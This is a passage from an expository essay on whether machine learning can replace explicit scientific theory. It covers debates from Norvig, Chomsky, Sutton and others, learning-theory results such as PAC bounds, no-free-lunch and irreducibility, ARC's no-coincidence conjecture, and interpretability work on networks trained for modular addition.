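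Norvig's defence against the charge that statistical models lack insight is less secure. He looked through an issue each of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than insight. This isn't strong evidence, because he chose the test and judged the results himself, and he warns that he may be biased. He also observes that Newton's law of gravity is a trained model, because experiments supply the constant G. That is true, but someone had already stated the form of the law, and G is only one number. A model that predicts each word from the previous two, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has a quadrillion numbers to fill in.

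Another of Norvig's examples seems to me to support most of Chomsky's case. If each of n judges shakes hands with all the others, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. For up to nine judges, a table would also work: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36. Norvig says these express the same theory, since they give the same answers for every court that can currently exist. But he adds that the formula is more useful if Congress appoints a tenth judge. The formula then gives 45, while the table has no entry for ten judges. This is the same advantage that the formula for a falling body had at 6 seconds, and it doesn't depend on a taste for elegance.

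Chomsky's position still requires language to have a formula of this sort, and Norvig gives reasons to doubt that it does. Chomsky had proposed that each language has a switch that determines whether speakers can drop the subject pronoun, and that the switch is on for Spanish and off for English. But English speakers also drop the pronoun, as in "looks like rain". Marr had similar doubts about theories of syntax. Later large language models made the engineering success hard to dispute, but they don't settle this disagreement, because a model can predict sentences very well whether or not a short theory of them exists.

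### Enough data to do without theory

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same sort of success. He claims that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all". He argues that scientists used to need models because they had too little data, and that now they have enough to look for correlations and act on those. He repeats Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", but applies it to data rather than matter.

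*The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay a new low point for the magazine. The physicist Sean Carroll responded more patiently in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example of a flood of data. The collider was expected to produce about 10 petabytes a second but store only about 15 petabytes a year, or a second and a half of its output. A system called the trigger decides almost at once which collisions to keep, so physicists need a theory of what an interesting collision looks like before they can collect the data.

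More data also can't replace a formulation when the cases change, as the six-second fall showed. Google's attempt to track influenza from search terms, begun the same year as the essay, later went badly wrong. I think Chris Anderson's argument is the weakest of those for learning without a formulation, because it requires theory to be unnecessary everywhere, while Breiman's only requires it to be unhelpful for some problems.

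### Methods that improve with computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a historical argument about AI research rather than science in general. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), describes a pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off or the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. Then someone else overtakes them by using search or learning with far more computation.

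His explanation is that computing power gets cheaper exponentially, while researchers plan as though it were constant. Adding human knowledge is the best way to make progress over the few years of a typical project, but the extra computation matters more over a longer period. In 1997 a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning has since replaced even more of the human knowledge.

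The pattern is impressive, but Sutton's examples all have features that favour learning. The rules of chess and Go determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can play itself millions of times and score every game correctly. It can't generate true outcomes for hepatitis patients this way. Speech and vision have no such rules, but people can easily check the answers and supply plenty of examples.

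Sutton also grants an exception, since modern vision networks still have convolution and certain kinds of invariance built in. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. If all 3,072 numbers in a small colour image feed into each of 1,024 outputs, that layer has over 3 million weights. A convolution with a 3-by-3 grid can produce the same number of outputs with 27 weights. It needs so few because of the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. People worked that out and built it in, and more computation hasn't made it obsolete. The knowledge that lasts may be the kind that is true of nearly every case and can be stated in one sentence.

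Monica Anderson, who writes about the epistemology of machine learning, recommends something similar for a different reason. Zeroth Principles' *Experimental Epistemology*, an introduction to her position, starts with the work that comes before any equation. An engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball has already decided that gravity and drag matter and that the ball's colour doesn't. Anderson calls this step *epistemic reduction*, which means discarding what is irrelevant in a messy situation until a usable model is left. She argues that science can begin only after this step, so it can't provide a method for it. She concludes that AI researchers should work out how machines can make the reduction by themselves.

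Monica Anderson's first premise seems right, and it identifies a gap in the methods of Descartes and Pólya. But it doesn't follow that science can't study this step, since psychologists can investigate how people ignore irrelevant detail as they would any other skill. Anderson also says that researchers can already measure how her principles affect the competence of AI systems, but she doesn't report any measurements. Present systems also do only part of the reduction. The learner in the falling-body example received times and distances because a person had already left out the colour, the weight and the day of the week.

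### Where theory comes back in

The philosopher Mel Andrews thinks that much of the talk about learning without theory rests on a mistaken idea of objectivity. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) calls this idea the *theory-free ideal*, the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Some scientists seem to hold this belief. Andrews quotes a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, which describes the standard use of machine learning as a search for hidden patterns that ignores both where the data came from and what is already known about the system.

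Andrews argues mainly that no use of machine learning is free of theory, because every learner needs assumptions that its data don't supply. The point goes back to David Hume, and the no-free-lunch theorems express it formally. People introduce these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Even measurement requires a view of what is worth measuring and at what scale. Physicists cool their instruments, for instance, because they already understand how heat disturbs a reading. Andrews worries that researchers who deny having assumptions will stop examining them and then mistake an arbitrary choice for a discovery.

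This is a decisive reply to Chris Anderson. It is much weaker against Breiman and Sutton, who don't claim to work without assumptions, because Andrews uses "theory" very broadly. A network's preference for smooth functions is an inductive bias, but it isn't knowledge of hepatitis.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, avoid this difficulty by asking only about *domain theory*, by which they mean the laws, models, working assumptions and vocabulary of the science in question. They agree with Andrews that scientists need it to use a model. But they argue that nobody needs it to build one, and they call this property *theory-indifference*. They contrast machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which in its usual form has three equations:

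- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population who can catch the disease, have it now, and have recovered or died. β and γ are the rates of infection and removal. Every symbol stands for something in the epidemic. The form of the equations comes from what epidemiologists know about contagion, and only the values of β and γ come from data. Economists have reused the model for financial risk, but they first had to assume that risk spreads among investors much as a disease spreads among people.

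By contrast, the paper describes a hypothetical network called Netty that has learned to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An engineer who knows nothing about knees can retrain it to detect arthritis, using knee scans of a similar format. For older brain-scan systems, neuroscientists chose measurements they knew were relevant to certain disorders, such as the thickness of the cortex. A convolutional network learns its own measurements from the pixels, and they may mean nothing to a neuroscientist.

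Termine and colleagues accept that domain theory still gets into the model through the data, since biologists, for example, organise their databases with biological concepts. They call this *theory-infection*, and they don't count it as part of building the model because other specialists usually prepare the data beforehand. An engineer doesn't need to know what arthritis looks like if a radiologist has already labelled the scans. Andrews does count the radiologist's work, so the two sides disagree partly about what building a model includes, and less about the facts than their conclusions suggest.

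The benefit claimed for theory-indifference is also limited. Termine and colleagues say that a model built without domain theory can perform optimally, but they mean accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. They mention other researchers who think domain theory would make models more reliable when conditions change, and they leave open whether scientists ought to use it. Some successful systems do use it, including AlphaFold, whose designers used knowledge of proteins to plan its architecture.

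### What people still have to state

Skin moles are a convenient test case because both kinds of system can tell harmless moles from melanomas, a dangerous cancer. A simple rule-based system could use the checklist that doctors teach patients: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour and a diameter over 6 millimetres. A learned system could be a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs.

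| What someone has to state | Rule-based system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Doctors want to find melanomas early | Doctors want to find melanomas early |
| The categories | Doctors define "melanoma" and "harmless" | Doctors apply the same definitions when they label the photographs |
| The data | Doctors choose cases to check the rule against | Doctors and engineers choose thousands of photographs to learn from |
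| The measure of success | Doctors weigh missed cancers against needless biopsies | Engineers choose a loss and a cut-off, with or without asking doctors |
| What to look at | Doctors list the four signs | Nobody states it |
| The rule | Doctors write, for example, "refer any mole with two or more signs" | Nobody states it |

The measure of success is easy to overlook. If 20 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, a system that calls every mole harmless is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. Another system that finds 19 of them but raises 80 false alarms is right only 91.9% of the time. An engineer who judges by accuracy alone will choose the useless system. The cut-off between harmless and dangerous matters in the same way. Termine and colleagues describe early programs that scored genetic mutations from 0 for harmless to 1 for cancer-causing. The researchers had to choose a cut-off, and usually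 did so on technical grounds, at 0.5 for example. An engineer who does the same with moles is making a medical decision about how many cancers to miss, perhaps without noticing.

Most of the formulation therefore remains, though parts of it have moved. The goal stays where it was. The categories move from written definitions into labels, which are harder to inspect because a doctor can read and dispute a definition but can only sample ten thousand labels. Engineers, rather than doctors, often set the measure of success. Learning does remove the rule and, in deep networks, the list of things to look at. These are only two of the table's six rows, but nobody can derive the answer for a new mole from the other four. A doctor who disagrees with the checklist can find the sign it got wrong, but can dispute only the network's answer.

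## What mathematics proves about learning and explanation

Even when a doctor can't check a network's rule, mathematics can, under some conditions, show how often the network will be wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the framework for such guarantees in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which treats learning as getting knowledge without explicit programming.

### Guarantees for a rule nobody has read

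The simplest guarantee applies to a learner that chooses from a finite list of rules, H, which includes the right one. The learner sees m examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and chooses any rule that fits every example. A rule is called bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases.

1. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
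2. The list has at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm).
3. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For example, if specifying a rule takes 20 yes-or-no choices, the list has 2²⁰ rules, or about a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 370 examples are enough for a 99% chance that every rule that fits all of them will be right on at least 95% of new cases. If the list doubles in size, only 14 more examples are needed.

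But the guarantee is useless if the list of rules is too long. Twenty yes-or-no signs can form 2²⁰ different inputs, so there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ possible rules for classifying them. For all these rules, the formula gives 14.5 million examples, about 14 times the number of possible inputs. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, it gives 444 million examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a network can still do well with fewer examples, though counting rules can't explain why it does.

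The guarantee also applies only to new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. If those are falls of up to 3 seconds, it covers new falls from the same range but not a fall of 6 seconds. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, which this formula doesn't account for. If secure ciphers exist, some rules are easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples.

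In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), Vladimir Vapnik, another founder of learning theory, advised people with limited data to solve their problem directly, and never to solve a more general problem on the way. This reverses the classic programme. Suppose doctors record 20 yes-or-no signs for each mole. To learn how common every combination of signs is, they would have to estimate about a million probabilities for melanomas and another million for harmless moles. If they only want to sort moles, this wastes data, because a rule that adds up weighted signs and compares the total with a cut-off has only 21 numbers to estimate.

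Newton did the opposite when he solved the general problem of motion and got the falling body as a special case. But he also had more data for the general problem, including observations of planets, tides and pendulums. Vapnik's advice is for people who have only the data for their own problem. It isn't a theorem, and it has exceptions. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed in 2001 that a crude model of how each class produces its signs can beat a direct classifier when examples are scarce, because the model's assumptions make up for the lack of data. A general solution also has more uses. Doctors who had all the probabilities could draw a conclusion about a patient with three signs unrecorded, but the rule with 21 numbers doesn't cover that case.

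### Why no learner is best on every problem

Valiant's guarantee assumes that the right rule is on the list. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), by David Wolpert, examines what happens without that assumption. In the earlier problem with ten inputs, the learner has seen six, so sixteen rules remain possible. Any set of predictions for the other four inputs is completely right under one rule and completely wrong under another. It gets three right under four rules, two right under six and one right under four. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, the average is two right out of four, whatever the learner predicts.

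Suppose the six known answers were all "yes". A learner that predicts "yes" for every unseen input has the same average score across all possible rules as one that predicts "no". More generally, Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on unseen inputs.

The theorem applies to scientists too. On this average, a physicist who fits ½gt² to three measurements predicts the next one no better than someone who guesses. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either explicit formulations or learned solutions.

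The usual reply is that real problems don't come evenly from all the possible ones. In most of the rules Wolpert averages over, the answers are scattered as if by coin tosses, so the known answers carry no information about the rest. Falling bodies and photographs of cats aren't like that. This reply seems right, but it means that any learner that does well on real problems does so because its inductive bias matches them. The theorem doesn't show what the match is, so researchers have to find it by experiment, for instance by training networks on problems whose law they already know.

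### When a short formulation exists

We can make the idea of a regular problem precise by asking how briefly someone can describe its data. Suppose a physicist times 1,000 falls that last between 1 and 3 seconds and measures each distance to the nearest millimetre. The distances run from 4.9 to 44.1 metres, so each has 39,200 possible values and takes about 15.3 bits to specify. If no measurement is off by more than a centimetre, someone who knows the formula and the times only has to record each error, which is one of 21 values.

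| Description of the distances | Bits per fall | Bits for 1,000 falls |
|---|---|---|
| A plain list | 15.3 | 15,300 |
| Straight lines joining the points at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, plus a list of misses | 10.3 | 10,300, plus about 50 for the points |
| The formula ½gt², plus a list of misses | 4.4 | 4,400, plus a few hundred for the formula |

The best description in this sense has the smallest combined length of the rule and the misses. Jorma Rissanen proposed this standard in 1978 under the name *minimum description length*. By this standard, the learner that joins the points earns some credit, since its straight lines capture about half of what the formula does.

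The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed computer. A short formulation of the data can exist only if this number is well below the length of the data, and counting shows that it seldom is. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Simon's phrase about a structure that is its own simplest description therefore applies to nearly all possible structures, including most of the rules in Wolpert's average, and science depends on the few that can be described more briefly.

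No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. If one existed, someone could write a program that goes through all strings in order, works out the complexity of each (the length of its shortest description), and prints the first whose complexity is over a million bits. That program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long. But it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

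A related theorem by Gregory Chaitin supports Marr's warning about ruling out a Type 1 theory. It shows that any consistent system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string is complex, even though almost all long strings are. We can therefore prove that data have a short description by producing one, but beyond that limit we can't prove that no such description exists.

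Even a short description may explain very little. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, discusses an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. AlphaZero is a network that learned board games by playing only against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the training method, along with a random seed, determines all of its weights. This is a very short description of the network, but using it requires repeating the whole training run, which produces the same unexplained weights. ARC researchers suspect that a useful account would be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. They admit that these ideas are half-baked.

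### Computations with no shortcut

A short, complete formulation can still be of little help with prediction. The standard examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update together at each step, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

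Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. A black block therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, so we can tell without running the automaton that a block of 101 cells disappears at step 51. Other rules produce patterns so irregular that Wolfram thought finding the row after a million steps would take about as much work as running all million. He called this *computational irreducibility*, and argued that it is common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

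Much less than this has been proved. Rule 110 is *universal*, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can answer every question about what rule 110 eventually does. But this result concerns the hardest starting rows, and typical ones may be easier. For most of the other irregular rules, Wolfram inferred irreducibility from watching them run. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that even the definition of irreducibility is loose. It isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, or how to distinguish a superficial shortcut from a real one.

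The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld had already shown that irreducibility may matter less than it seems to. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they looked for simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single new value, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own.

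Rule 146, for example, turns a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was the only black cell of the three. The result looks random. But if we divide the cells into blocks of three, count a block as black only when all its cells are black, and look only at every third step, the blocks follow rule 128 exactly. This works because three black cells in a row can appear only below five black cells in a row, which need seven the step before, which need nine the step before that. So a block is black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were entirely black.

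In this way Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 can't be coarsened this way or need larger blocks than they could search. A coarse version may itself be complicated, or may carry almost no information, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be provably irreducible. Its predictable coarse version tracks a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces, so it correctly predicts that the pattern will be absent from the first step on. Rule 146 gives a more interesting result, but nobody has proved that the rule is irreducible. Its coarse version also loses most of the detail. One block in eight is black in a random starting row, but only one in 512 is black after three steps.

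So a system can be irreducible at the lowest level and still behave predictably at a higher one, as the gas law had already suggested. But neither result guarantees that the predictable behaviour will be what someone wants to know about.

Wolfram applied his idea to learning in 2024. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he replaces a neural network with a grid that uses one of two automaton rules at each position. Training changes the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. One task was to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The method succeeded easily, but most of the grids it found looked like a jumble that happened to work. Wolfram could also build a solution by hand, with a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but training normally didn't find that solution.

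Wolfram concludes that learning picks useful pieces out of a vast supply of complicated computations, and that nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. The experiment supports the weaker but more useful conclusion that training can miss a simple solution, so a messy learned solution isn't evidence that the problem is messy. Wolfram says only that one can expect the jumbled grids to be irreducible, and he judges this mostly from how they look. He also allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, such as the smooth curves that describe how error falls during training, but doubts that these reveal much about how a system reaches its answers.

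*The limited upside of interpretability* uses irreducibility to argue against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by identifying its internal parts and what each computes. According to the essay, the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI agent will do in an environment is usually to run it there. The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, because it spent a great deal of money on simulating a brain from its neurons up. A commenter replied that people can't predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but that someone who knew roughly how it worked inside could predict that it would win.

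The reply seems stronger than the argument. Nobody has shown that trained networks are irreducible. An image classifier also finishes after a fixed number of layers, so anyone who wants its answer for one image can run it. Researchers want to know how it will behave on all the images they haven't tried, and irreducibility doesn't settle that because it is about the time needed to follow a single run.

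### Why prediction doesn't fix the cause

Some questions remain unanswered no matter how well a model predicts. Suppose a barometer's needle is low on half of all days, and a storm follows 90% of the low readings and 10% of the high ones. In one causal model, the low needle causes the storm, while in another, low air pressure causes both. Both models imply the same records: 45% of days have a low needle and a storm, 45% have neither, 5% have only a low needle, and 5% have only a storm.

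Now suppose someone pushes the needle down to "low". In the first model, the probability of a storm is 0.9. In the second, the needle's position is no longer evidence about the pressure, so the probability is the same as on any day, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Judea Pearl writes this quantity as P(storm | do(low)) to distinguish it from P(storm | low), which is 0.9 in both models.

Another million days of records wouldn't distinguish the models, because they make the same predictions for every day on which nobody touches the needle. People know which model is right because they know how barometers work. Valiant's guarantee doesn't apply to days when someone forces the needle, because those days come from a different distribution. Cox's question about X-rays was also about the effect of an intervention.

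This limit applies to any method that relies only on observation, learned or not. A meteorologist who wrote down an equation linking the needle to storms, and knew nothing else, would make the same mistake. A learner could get the answer right if its examples included days on which someone had set the needle at random.

Observing three or more quantities can sometimes narrow down which ones cause the others. Suppose a sprinkler runs on a timer, so its use is independent of rain. But on days when the lawn is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran. This pattern is consistent with rain and the sprinkler each being able to wet the lawn, and hard to reconcile with the wet lawn causing both. The inference assumes that the independence in the data isn't a coincidence.

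### Whether every striking property has a reason

The results so far leave open whether an explanation of a trained network exists at all. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) approaches this question through the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nearly everyone believes that each digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason. The reason needn't be a proof. Mathematicians have a good informal argument for why primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1, but their only proof rests on unproved assumptions.

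To turn the principle into something one could prove or refute, ARC uses *reversible circuits*. These are networks of simple logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Let a circuit C take 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a checking program V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it receives), and meets two conditions:

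- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P is so rare that chance seems very unlikely to explain it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2⁻ⁿ probability of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is about (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) to the power 2²ⁿ, or roughly e^(−2ⁿ). This is about one in 5,000 for n = 3, where there are 64 such inputs, and about one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits do have the property, but the obvious examples have it for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

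The conjecture is much weaker with 99% than it would be with 100%, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they have enough structure to make the property plausible. With 100%, V could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This means roughly that whenever a "yes" answer to a type of question has a short proof, a "no" answer has one too. Most experts think that is false, and so does ARC.

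Researchers disagree about whether even this weaker statement is true. In the discussion beneath *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of its defenders concedes that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. The defenders have looked at small circuits with property P and could immediately see why they had it, but nobody knows whether this holds for larger circuits. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than expected, but decided the case was too simple to be informative.

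One commenter raised Wolfram's view that many mathematical facts are true for no reason beyond the computation that makes them true. The reply accepted this for facts that aren't surprising. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each of 1,024 places, about ten occurrences need no explanation. ARC chose property P because one wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. This answers the simplest form of the objection but still relies on the intuition that the conjecture is supposed to test.

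The conjecture remains open and may stay so for a long time. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a disproof would also show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would settle one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Its author still leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

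The conjecture bears on machine learning because a trained network also has a property that would be outrageous in a random one, namely very low error on the training data. ARC believes that such properties always have a structural explanation, and would consider changing its research direction if the conjecture were false. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) argues that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, the paper argues, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

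They also propose a version for neural networks, in which the rare property is that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. For that to be rare, a random network must give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They show that very wide and deep networks do this if and only if the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, and ReLU does once about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

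Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may not be the kind a scientist hopes for. ARC requires only that a program can check and use the advice, not that a person can understand it. The conjecture is also only about whether the advice exists, which leaves open how hard it would be to find. Such advice could partly replace an explicit formulation, because someone could derive a reliable conclusion from it without necessarily understanding the network any better.

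ARC has made more progress on calculating a network's behaviour from its weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study plain layered networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate such a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. Their method instead calculates statistics of the units' values, such as averages and correlations, in each layer from those in the layer before. For networks with a fixed number of layers and units that apply polynomial functions, they prove that the method reaches high accuracy in fewer steps than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width.

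In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best methods did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 to within 30%, whereas sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing zero.

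These guarantees hold only for random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require a record of the training. Cryptography gives a reason to think so, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from reading it than from its inputs and outputs. If a trained network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to look for structure as training introduces it. ARC has not yet worked out any non-trivial example in full.

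## Experiments on networks trained where the law is known

Trained networks are easier to study when researchers already know the law behind the data. Researchers can train a network only on examples generated from the law, then check whether the network's solution is equivalent to that law. The most complete result comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

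### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 at a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with a modulus of 113. Transformers are the kind of network behind language models. An attention step combines information from different positions in the input, and layers of simple units then process the result. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

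The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found trigonometry. Let p be the modulus, let k be a whole number called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network then works as follows:

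1. It turns each input into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. It finds the point for the sum with two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
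4. It repeats this for a few values of k, adds up the scores, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

If the modulus is prime, as 113 is, the cosine in step 3 reaches 1 only for the right answer. Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees for k = 1. The inputs lie at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, and the second gives 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps from the start, so the answer is 2.

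| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and an answer that is one too high gets about −2.

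A pattern in the weights might have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also tested what happened when they changed the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They then replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which is a fully explicit formula. The loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, so the formula performed better than the network itself.

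They also tracked how the formula developed during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the trigonometric solution, but its error on unseen pairs hardly changed. That error fell only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. So for most of this period, testing the network on new cases would not have shown that it was learning a general rule. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

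In Marr's terms, Nanda and colleagues recovered an algorithm. They already had the theory of what the network was computing, because they had chosen addition as the task.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a slightly different network can solve the same problem another way. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention step was constant. Ordinary attention gives a network an easy way to multiply, which the identities in step 2 require. The standard network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the one with constant attention used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

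The Pizza algorithm averages the two input points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) times the point at angle w(a+b)/2, so its direction depends on the sum but its distance from the centre depends on the difference. The score for each answer c is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 have the same answer, but for k = 1 the factor is 0.90 for the first pair and only 0.22 for the second. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle even though 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers.

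The network overcomes this by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used both algorithms at once, and others that didn't arrange the numbers in a circle.

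In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. If they are right, the difference between the two is less discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining one network will explain others like it. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists below 91. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use a looser version of this method. Each unit responds to a set of answers that are close together on its own circle, and units with enough different frequencies together leave only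 one possible answer.

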